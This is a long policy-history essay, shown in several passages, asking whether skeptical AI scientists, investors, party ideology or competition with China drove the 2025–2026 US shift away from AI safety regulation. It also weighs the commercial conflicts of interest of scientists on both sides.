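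The passage on open-weight models is a closer match. The AI Action Plan says that start-ups need models that don't tie them to one supplier, and that academic research depends on access to weights. Li had made the argument about academic research when she opposed SB 1047. The plan adds that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value", so the leading ones should be American. LeCun had told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that openness would lead the world's industry to build on an American standard. Rubio questioned witnesses at that hearing and signed the plan 22 months later.

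Ng also supported preemption. In his newsletter in July 2025, he regretted the moratorium's defeat. He argued that lobbyists are most likely to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and people misunderstand it, and that a moratorium would have given regulators time to learn which risks were real. The administration wanted the same policy for similar reasons.

Because of the skeptics, no one could truthfully say that all AI scientists feared a catastrophe. An official who doubted the danger in 2025 could cite a Turing Award winner who agreed.

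This case is reasonable and rests on more than LeCun's fame, but its weakness is that it consists almost entirely of resemblances. The four checks used for the earlier cases (timing, citation, access and rival causes) help show which of those resemblances are evidence of influence.

### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

Trump promised to cancel Biden's order more than a year before he returned to office. At a rally in Iowa in early December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed it, he said he would cancel it on his first day and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise to cancel the order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration presses AI agenda at odds with Europe's* described the first measures of 2025 as fulfilling campaign promises.

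This doesn't quite rule out the scientists' influence. LeCun signed the Andreessen Horowitz letter against the order a month before Trump's Iowa rally, early enough to have influenced what Trump said there. Ng's Senate statement came too late, a few days after the rally. But the letter LeCun signed was about start-ups and open-source developers, while Trump talked about censorship. If Trump had taken the idea from LeCun, he would probably have repeated some of LeCun's reasons.

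The timing also counts against the idea that Vance learned about regulatory capture from scientists. He made the argument at a Senate hearing in July 2024, well before Paris and shortly before he became Trump's running mate. By then investors had been making it for at least a year. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay in June 2023 that compared the big AI companies to bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. That September the investor Bill Gurley gave a widely watched talk on regulatory capture at a conference that Sacks helped host. Ng and LeCun made their best-known accusations a month later.

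The investors are the more likely source of Vance's argument, because he had been a venture capitalist before he entered politics and Andreessen had put money into his fund. He could also have heard it from the scientists, or worked it out himself, since economists have taught it for half a century.

Later, the scientists sometimes spoke after the officials. Ng praised Vance's focus on opportunity within days of the Paris speech. LeCun warned Senator Chris Murphy about regulatory capture in November 2025, a month after Sacks accused Anthropic of it. By then the two groups were reinforcing each other, so similar wording can't show who influenced whom.

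### Whom the officials cited

Trump cited no scientist in his January order, but that is weak evidence that scientists didn't influence him. Presidents mostly cite statutes and earlier orders in executive orders, and would be unlikely to name a computer scientist even if one had changed their mind.

The Action Plan is a better test because it has footnotes and a good deal of argument. Its opening footnotes cite executive orders, laws, a government framework for managing AI risk, and Vance's speech. The plan cites Vance for the claim that regulation helps incumbents, though Ng or LeCun would have been obvious authorities. Its two domestic parts, on innovation and infrastructure, do not name Ng, LeCun or Li. Vance's four main points in Paris were about American leadership, regulation, political bias and jobs. He did not name an AI scientist in any of them, and he did not argue that catastrophe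 was unlikely. Someone who agrees with Hinton about extinction could accept everything Vance said on those four subjects.

Sacks came closest to the skeptics' technical case in August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed reception. He wrote on X that the "doomer" story, in which one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, had been wrong. Instead, he said, the leading models were close in performance and kept overtaking each other. He added that models still could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work. LeCun would agree with much of this, but Sacks cited Balaji Srinivasan for it, an entrepreneur and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

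Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote the same month that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been harmful and was now effectively disproved. He did not base the claim on any scientist's work. Speaking to the UN Security Council in September, Kratsios called worry about existential risk an ideological fixation, along with social equity and climate alarm. His remark was political, whereas LeCun had made an empirical claim to the same body nine months earlier, saying there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI.

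Outside supporters of the new policy also relied little on the skeptics. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacks Biden's "fear-based" approach and praises the Paris speech. It draws on Wired, an Oxford academic and a scholar at the Hudson Institute, but not on Ng or LeCun.

Sacks and Krishnan post very often, and nobody seems to have published a full count of whom they cite. They may well have shared something by LeCun or Ng. A few such posts would not change the conclusion, because officials do not mention the scientists where they set out their reasons.

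Bayes' rule suggests how much weight this absence deserves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the scientists shaped the officials' views (these numbers are invented). If they did, perhaps there was a 60% chance that one of them would be named in the plan, the Paris speech or the main statements by Sacks and Kratsios. If they did not, perhaps there was still a 20% chance, since politicians like a famous ally. The odds after finding no name are then

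1 × (0.40 / 0.80) = 0.5

which lowers the probability of influence from 50% to about 33%. The missing names therefore count against the scientists without settling the matter.

The academics might have influenced one phrase. Lutnick's department said that CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that also appears in Newsom's veto message and in Zoe Lofgren's letter against SB 1047. Lofgren's letter cited Kapoor and Narayanan. But two ordinary words are weak evidence of copying, and the department applied them differently. It counted biological and chemical weapons among the demonstrable risks, whereas Lofgren thought those dangers lacked evidence.

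The Action Plan also partly matches the skeptics' position. It identifies slow adoption by large organizations, especially in fields such as health care, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same diagnosis three months earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, but they welcomed slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, while the administration wanted to speed it up with a "try-first" culture. Even if the White House took the diagnosis from their paper, it rejected their advice to be cautious in those areas.

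### Investors inside, scientists outside

None of the prominent skeptics held a post in the administration in 2025. Sacks was a venture investor before he became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Kratsios had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and later for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Kratsios and Sacks also became co-chairs of the president's council of science advisers. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Action Plan, was a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047.

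Li had been closer to the Biden administration. She sat on an AI safety board that its Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024, until the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees in January 2025.

Investors also had access to the vice president. On 18 March 2025 Vance spoke in Washington at the American Dynamism Summit, which Andreessen Horowitz runs. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he begins by thanking "Ben and Mark", apparently the firm's founders, Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, and says he just greeted Ben backstage. He used the speech to promote deregulation and American dominance in AI, according to Nextgov's *'We shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence,' Vance advises US workers* (2025).

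LeCun, meanwhile, was attacking the administration. In March 2025 he wrote that the United States seemed determined to destroy its public research funding system, and he encouraged Europe to recruit the scientists who wanted to leave. The White House later asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Scientists such as LeCun and Li should have had the most authority on research funding, so a government that followed their lead would probably not have made that request.

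LeCun's hostility to the president makes a direct alliance very unlikely. It also gave Sacks little reason to cite him, even if Sacks found his arguments useful, so the scarcity of citations is weaker evidence that LeCun had no influence. Ng is a better test because he approved of Vance's speech and of preemption and was safer to quote, but the officials did not cite him much either.

### The rival explanations

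Several possible causes of the turn have dates, and a cause can't explain a measure that came before it.

| Possible cause | Date | Measures that came later |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's testimony and the letter to Biden | September to November 2023 | All |
| Republican platform | July 2024 | All |
| Investors' endorsements of Trump | June and July 2024 | All |
| DeepSeek's R1 model | 20 January 2025 | All except the revocation |
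| Company submissions on the Action Plan | March 2025 | The renaming, the moratorium, the plan and the December order |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The December order |

**Investors and donors** are the most likely drivers of the turn after Trump himself. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him the following month, citing Biden's treatment of start-ups, including AI companies, as a main reason. Within a year, people from their circles were writing federal AI policy. Their influence would explain the talk of "little tech" in Vance's Paris speech and the support for open models.

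Investors who opposed federal rules on catastrophic risk took jobs writing federal AI policy, and this seems to have mattered more than campaign donations. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to elect Trump and other Republicans, far more than Andreessen or Horowitz, and he had signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047. If donations had simply bought a policy, federal rules on catastrophic risk might have done better.

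**Party ideology** explains the parts of the turn that no skeptical scientist asked for. Vance complained in Paris about image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. The Action Plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Li had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring bias, and Ng had told the Senate that misinformation was the main danger of chatbots. On these subjects the scientists disagreed with the party, and policy followed the party's position.

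Ng distinguished AI technology from its applications, and wanted light rules on models together with strict rules on dangerous uses. The administration adopted the light rules on models, but on uses it ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations to make sure that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". An official following Ng's advice would also have wanted strict rules on dangerous uses.

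**Competition with China** became more important as the year went on. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, and a week later the news cut Nvidia's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. The release cannot have caused the revocation, which Trump had promised 13 months earlier, and he did not mention China in the order that followed. By February R Street was calling the "DeepSeek moment" a wake-up call for America. In July the Action Plan compared competition in AI to the space race.

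Vance gave the clearest evidence of this motive in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years, and that he worried about the subject. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he said he did not know, because China might continue and get ahead. So Vance thought that a rival made caution risky, the same doubt Rubio had raised in front of LeCun in 2023. He had not concluded from LeCun or anyone else that the danger was imaginary.

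LeCun had disputed this reading of DeepSeek in January 2025, telling people who thought China was overtaking the United States that open models were instead overtaking closed ones. The Action Plan supported open models largely because of China, so on this point it accepted his policy but rejected his reason for it.

Competition with China does not fully explain the turn either. In July 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling one of its AI chips to China, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful one. A government that cared only about beating China in AI would not have done that. Fear of China probably strengthened a policy that Trump's officials already favored and gave them an answer to people who asked for limits on AI.

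**Company submissions** may have affected the details of the Action Plan. The White House asked for public comments in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state laws, Meta argued for open models, and Anthropic wanted the government to keep testing models for national security risks. Each company got some of what it asked for. OpenAI and Google also wanted the government to defend their use of copyrighted material in training, but the plan did not do so. Nonprofits contributed as well. The Federation of American Scientists, whose causes included interpretability, said that the plan contained proposals that echoed its own.

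Business groups welcomed the general direction. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the Paris speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". But the companies submitted their requests two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so they were helping to add detail to a policy whose direction he had already set.

GPT-5 came out too late to explain any of the policy turn except the December order, and Sacks read too much into it. He was right that several companies were competing closely. That is relevant to concerns about monopoly, but it doesn't show that progress had slowed, and the time horizons METR measured kept growing with GPT-5 and later models. The administration had been trying to preempt state laws since the spring, so Sacks was using the disappointment with GPT-5 to defend a policy he already had, much as one would expect from Boswell's account of expert knowledge.

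### Cause, language and political cost

The evidence that skeptical scientists caused the turn is weak. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's AI executive order for his own reasons, investors who shared the scientists' views held the relevant posts, and officials overruled the scientists on research funding and bias. If LeCun and Ng had said nothing after 2022, Trump would almost certainly still have revoked the order, and Vance would probably have given much the same speech.

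Open-weight models are a partial exception, but the scientists' clearest success on that issue came before the turn. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting these models, with the help of Kapoor and Narayanan's work on marginal risk. Trump's officials kept that position, supported it more enthusiastically, and gave it a geopolitical purpose.

There is better evidence that the skeptics helped to supply the turn's language. The charge of regulatory capture, the complaint about fear-mongering and the case for open models all appear in the statements of both groups. The investors are at least as likely a source, and they made the charge of regulatory capture earlier than the scientists did. The scientists could add credibility, because an investor who says that safety rules protect big companies may have a financial interest in small ones. The argument also persuaded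 people who worry about AI. In *Emergency blog post*, a reaction to Vance's Paris speech, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, agreed with Vance that governments should be wary of industry capture, but insisted that some safety rules were less onerous than their critics believed.

The skeptics plausibly made the turn politically easier, though this is the hardest of these claims to test. Because scientists were divided over AI risk, Democrats could not say that Trump was defying them when he revoked Biden's order, as they could when he withdrew from the Paris climate agreement the same day. But officials who rely on experts to deflect criticism usually mention them, as Newsom did with Li. Trump's officials rarely did, perhaps because few voters had heard of the order and revoking it carried little political risk.

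Preemption did have a political downside, because Republican governors, state attorneys general and parents' groups all campaigned against the moratorium in June 2025. Most of them were defending laws on child safety, deepfakes and consumer protection, so a scientist's assurance that AI would not escape human control gave them no reason to stop.

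## Do commercial interests discredit either side?

Skeptical scientists have often answered warnings about AI by asking who profits from them. Ng and LeCun accuse companies such as Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but most of the leading scientists on both sides have had employers, investors or donors with a stake in the dispute. A fair comparison requires asking the same questions about each scientist: what they stood to gain, whether their audience knew about it, and whether they held their view before they had that interest.

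### LeCun at Meta and after

De Agostini notes that LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 and stayed for 12 years, seven of them as chief AI scientist. The company, now called Meta, makes its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models cost it little, and it hurt rivals that charged for theirs. A law that discouraged open weights would have damaged this strategy.

LeCun's confidence about human control predates the strategy. He argued with Russell about the coffee robot in 2019, more than three years before the first Llama model. He wasn't defending Llama, though he already worked for Facebook and may have had some general sympathy for his industry.

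LeCun's departure from Meta in November 2025 is a better test of whether he was only speaking for the company, since he would then have had little reason to continue. After leaving, he told *The New York Times*, in an interview relayed by Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru”. Pionierul AI care a primit „Nobelul” informaticii avertizează*, that he had never believed AI systems were inherently dangerous or that it was a mistake to make them available to everyone. He has also kept campaigning for open weights.

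LeCun now has a different interest. In March 2026 investors valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion before adding their own money, according to Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), an announcement from one of the lead investors. The company's prospects depend on something better than language models being possible. LeCun had criticized language models while Meta was spending heavily on them, so he didn't invent the criticism to raise money. But Observer reports that AMI Labs began as a project inside his laboratory at Meta, with support from Mark Zuckerberg, so his own research program already depended on his being right.

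The Cathay Capital announcement also describes AMI's future systems as "controllable and safe". LeCun's belief that people can control advanced AI is now part of his company's pitch to investors, which is a reason to want outside tests of that belief.

LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that he worked for Meta, but the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 listed only his university post.

### What readers knew about World Labs

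Fei-Fei Li's case is the most awkward for the skeptics, because an investor in her start-up also supported the campaign against SB 1047. She founded World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces, in April 2024. On 6 May, Goldman (2024), citing Reuters, reported in Fortune that the company's investors included Andreessen Horowitz. In July, the *Financial Times* put its value at more than $1 billion, according to OODA Loop's *‘Godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li builds $1bn start-up in 4 months*. Fortune published Li's article against the bill on 6 August.

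By August, anyone who looked could have found Li's connection to the start-up she had founded, though press reports relied on unnamed sources and she had not yet officially launched the company. Li did not mention the start-up in her Fortune article, where she argues on behalf of universities and "little tech", and the author's note calls her a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI". On 26 August, Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had sided with her, and again described her by her work at Stanford and Google.

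Lovely complained in the socialist magazine Jacobin (*With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*) that neither Fortune nor the politicians had disclosed the investment. He wrote that the House members' letter to Newsom and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's article prominently. By then Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune (2024).

World Labs launched on 13 September with $230 million. Martin Casado, who had helped organize the 2023 letter to President Biden, announced his firm's investment the same day in Casado and Wang (2024), *What's In a World?*. Fortune named the company in its report on the veto, Brice (2024), *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, but by then Newsom had already vetoed the bill and chosen Li to help write the next rules.

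Fortune should have told its readers about the investment, and Li should have made sure that it did. It is harder to say whether the investment shaped her opinion. She doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the bill before she founded World Labs, so the timing doesn't settle the question. Her concern about academic research predated the company, as she had been asking the federal government to pay for university computing since 2020.

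The bill posed little direct threat to Li's company, World Labs. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and World Labs, which had 20 employees, would have had to spend over two fifths of its funds on a single model to be covered. A more plausible worry is that a founder avoids contradicting her lead investor, in this case Andreessen Horowitz, on a subject the investor cares about. Yet Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li Raises $230 Million for New Startup World Labs* (2024) lists Geoffrey Hinton among the company's investors, and Hinton had signed the letter in which Bengio and colleagues supported SB 1047. A financial stake in World Labs evidently did not determine a scientist's view of the bill, though a founder depends on Andreessen Horowitz much more than a minor investor does. Li was still running the company when she later helped write the report that Wiener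 used to support SB 53.

### Ng's portfolio

Ng launched AI Fund in 2018 with $175 million to create and invest in companies that apply AI to particular industries. Such companies gain from cheap, capable open-weight models and would suffer if a law made those models scarce. But Ng had already dismissed the danger in 2015, when he worked for the Chinese company Baidu. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

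His advice also partly conflicts with his commercial interests. Ng wants governments to regulate applications instead of models, which would put the burden on the kind of company that AI Fund builds, though the stricter rules he favors for heavily used services would still spare most start-ups. In April 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, so he now has a duty to shareholders who profit from Anthropic, whose lobbying worries him. His opinions are hard to predict from these mixed interests.

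### Hinton, Bengio and Amodei

Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the advocates' best evidence of sincerity, because he gave up a position to criticize the industry freely. He gave up less than a younger researcher would have, since he was 75 and had said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He also kept a financial interest in AI through World Labs and Radical Ventures, a Canadian investment firm. He warns about the danger even though that interest would give him a reason to play it down.

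Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, in June 2025, two years after he signed both public appeals. It is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that makes honest predictions about the world but has no goals of its own and does not act. The laboratory had raised $30 million at launch, according to Fortune (2025). LawZero (2025) names its early donors as the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that the Gates Foundation has since joined them.

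LawZero says its nonprofit status insulates it from market and government pressure, but it still faces pressure to please donors, several of whom give money because they fear a catastrophe. It therefore has reason to present the danger as both serious and solvable. Bengio told Goldman that his work there had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", and acknowledged that most researchers focused on catastrophic risk did not share this view. He may well be right, but he is also judging his own project. He admits that scientists can deceive themselves in this way, because people avoid thoughts that threaten their image of themselves. He said he had avoided thinking about the dangers of his research until he began to fear for his children's future.

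Dario Amodei has by far the largest financial interest. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the combined stake of Amodei and his six co-founders at about 10%, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. But even LeCun, in the post that NDTV quotes, traces Amodei's warnings back to 2019, two years before Anthropic existed.

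Warnings about AI may not help sell shares. They imply that the product is powerful, which may attract investors, but they also invite regulation and frighten customers. LeCun himself, in the interview De Agostini reports, called talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. If he is right, Amodei's motive is unlikely to be marketing, although Amodei could still hope for rules that favor his company. Anthropic's prospectus also warned that AI might behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but this adds little evidence of sincerity because a company that hides a known risk from investors can expect lawsuits.

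Investors have not divided neatly between the camps. Nvidia has put money into AMI Labs and World Labs, and it was one of the companies due to invest in Anthropic alongside the share sale, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in LeCun's and Li's companies, and Schmidt Sciences, which he co-founded, gave money to Bengio's organization.

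### Open Philanthropy and the Senate fellows

Donors can also influence a debate by deciding which experts are available. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum and often gives priority to catastrophic risks.

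Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who organized the Insight Forums with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had one who had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, and more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, a large policy research organization. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked another group of recipients to keep it off the public internet.

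Politico also described ties to companies that might benefit from licensing. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, whose work on AI safety Lofgren later cited against SB 1047, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

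The foundation and its grantees disputed much of this. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said that it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, that many of its grantees did not share its worries, and that rules on the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute did not screen applicants for their beliefs, but Politico found a 2022 document saying the program would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the program valued ideological diversity. RAND said Alstott had asked for secrecy because the proposal was unfinished.

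The answer about profit is fairly convincing. Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", even though his company would supposedly have benefited. The answer about influence is less convincing. A donor who pays people already worried about catastrophe doesn't need to tell them what to say, and a senator without technical staff will hear more from them than from unfunded experts. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found a similar pattern among new policy groups.

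Money may have helped the advocates of limits get heard, but the results in Congress were modest. Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", and seven months later he and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of dangerous models. Heinrich, Rounds and Young had fellows too, but in their roadmap with Schumer they mostly asked for further study. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. RAND's findings also did not always suit its donor. The French committee relied on a RAND study when it played down the biological danger.

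### Testimony and argument

When a scientist says that AI is safe or dangerous, a listener who can't check the claim has to judge how likely the scientist would be to say it if it were false. An interest changes that judgment. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and that a disinterested expert would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false (the numbers are invented). Hearing it raises the probability to 80%. An expert who profits from the claim might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. The odds are then

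1 × (0.90 / 0.60) = 1.5

which is a probability of only 60%. The expert's word still counts for something, just less. By the same reasoning, a claim against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, as when LeCun criticized language models while working for a company that built them.

An argument is different because the listener can examine it without trusting the speaker. Ng argues that a compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, and his fund's companies would benefit if lawmakers agreed. But distillation does let capable models fall below a threshold, and Amodei has described the technique himself. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that once a company releases a model's weights, the model is "entirely out of your hands". This claim suits him commercially because Anthropic sells closed models, but it is also true, and the companies that signed the 2026 letter in favor of open weights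 conceded it.

People with a commercial interest may still choose which true arguments to make, so a lawmaker also needs to hear from their opponents. Commercial interests matter most where outsiders have to take a claim on trust, such as Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million, AMI's promise of safe systems, and anything Anthropic reports about its own models without letting others check.

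### How people react to disclosed conflicts

The best-designed experiments on disclosure come from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and its stated funder: a drug company, the National Institutes of Health, or none. Compared with government funding, company funding roughly halved the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug. The doctors discounted rigorous company trials as heavily as weak ones. Their suspicion of the companies was reasonable, but a rigorous design should have reduced it.

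Laypeople may go further and treat a commercial interest as a reason to reject a claim. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Ralph Barnes and colleagues gave scientific claims to 439 students and 199 other adults. Some read an attack on the evidence for a claim, and others read an attack on the scientist who made it. Alleging a conflict of interest reduced belief in the claim about as much as criticizing the evidence or alleging fraud did. LeCun's charge against Amodei and Lovely's against Li could therefore persuade people who never look at the arguments.

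Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make a person's advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had some participants advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the other person guessed too high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for the increase.

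None of these experiments involved AI scientists, and a task with a jar of coins is very different from a Senate hearing. But they suggest that a line about World Labs under Li's article would have made some readers trust her less, including readers who had no good reply to her argument about open models.

### What lawmakers asked

Senators sometimes brought up Amodei's and LeCun's corporate employers. Hawley mentioned Google's stake in Anthropic when he complained about corporate control of AI, and Wyden treated LeCun as someone who could answer for Meta. Neither senator used the witness's employer to question his scientific judgment.

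Politicians had less help identifying the commercial interests of scientists who appeared as independent experts. Since 2021 the House has required witnesses to say whether they hold a position in an organization with an interest in the subject of a hearing. No such rule applies to newspaper articles or open letters, which Li and most of the other scientists used to reach California's politicians. Pelosi praised Li without mentioning her start-up, although Pelosi's staff could have read about it and its investors in Fortune in May.

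## Did the skeptics neutralize the scientists who call for limits?

Hinton and Bengio have asked governments for limits on AI since 2023, and at the start of December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on catastrophic risk from AI. LeCun and Ng argued against such laws throughout. They neutralized the advocates only if the advocates' demands failed, and failed because other experts contradicted them. If a bill dies because the president wants to beat China, the scientists who supported it have lost, but they haven't been neutralized by the skeptics.

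If the skeptics neutralized the advocates of limits, demands that the skeptics opposed should have done worse than demands they accepted, and officials who refused limits should have mentioned that experts disagree. The advocates should have done better in 2026, when the heads of AI companies repeated the advocates' warnings. Public support for regulation should have weakened, or at least stayed low, during the years of open dispute.

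### Five demands and their results

The most radical demand came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

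Under the first condition, expert disagreement would delay companies rather than regulation, because companies would have to wait until LeCun and Hinton agreed. But advocates first need politicians to pass the ban while scientists still disagree. Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence': US Senator warns Trump, Xi on AI race...* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders called for such a ban in September 2026. Congress has not adopted one.

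The advocates did better with modest demands in the states. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and in December New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Starting in January 2027, the act requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois lawmakers also took up the subject in SB 315.

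| Demand | Result by early December 2026 | Did the skeptics oppose it? | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause in training (2023) | No leading laboratory joined; some companies later chose short delays of their own | Yes, LeCun and Ng | Competition between companies and with China |
| Ban on superintelligence (2025) | No US law | LeCun opposes limits on research in general | Competition with China; the White House's policy |
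| Binding federal rules | Biden's reporting duty, which Trump revoked; bills pending | Yes, if the rules cover models | Party control and slow lawmaking |
| Transparency and incident reports | Law in California, New York and the EU | Divided: Ng attacked RAISE, while Li's group recommended such duties | Lawmakers' retreat from stricter bills |
| Outside audits | No federal duty; California dropped its plan | Mostly not | Company opposition |

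The results only partly fit the theory. LeCun and Ng fought hard against the pause, and it failed. But California left the audits of SB 1047 out of SB 53, even though Ng had said in 2023 that he would welcome more auditing and Li's group had recommended that outsiders assess the models. Ng also attacked the RAISE bill in his newsletter in July 2025, and a weaker version of it became law. Five demands are too few to establish a pattern, and some would burden developers more than others. A ban on superintelligence would probably have failed even if every scientist had signed the statement. Audits would be a much smaller burden, so their failure in California without much scientific opposition is better evidence that something besides the skeptics' opposition mattered.

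Money may best explain why Governor Hochul narrowed New York's RAISE Act before she signed it, leaving a law that resembles California's SB 53. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored RAISE, when he ran for Congress. A scientist's newsletter can also give a governor reasons to narrow a bill, but it can't threaten her allies at the next election as a well-funded campaign can.

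The pause failed because competing laboratories would not stop, as Ng had predicted. His correct prediction does not show that he caused the failure. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called this very substantial in a race whose American leaders are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI...* If six weeks is a large sacrifice for a company whose chief executive wants everyone to slow down, companies that did not want to slow down were never likely to pause for six months. A few weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year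 before.

### The warnings of 2026

Until 2026 a politician could see the dispute as one among professors, with the companies somewhere in the background. During that year more of the warnings came from inside the laboratories. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Hinton and Bengio published a paper with co-authors who included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei wrote that month that slowing down might buy a year or two for safety research, and that "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", in a passage quoted by PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time...* (2026)

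Some staff were blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable".

When reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He worried that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't win in AI, and he put its lead over China at about a year. Nine days later he wrote on social media that the government would look out for anything bad and could deal with it through the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six AI companies. The Associated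 Press reported that they promised internal controls and an outside auditor, but the accord is voluntary.

In the remarks that Constantin quotes, Trump cites no scientist. That is weak evidence on its own, since few presidents would cite one in a brief exchange with reporters. But his reason also doesn't depend on the skeptics, because someone can accept Hinton's 10% and still think that China would build the dangerous machine first, as Vance had suggested in 2025. The administration also didn't treat powerful models as harmless. In June it had blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

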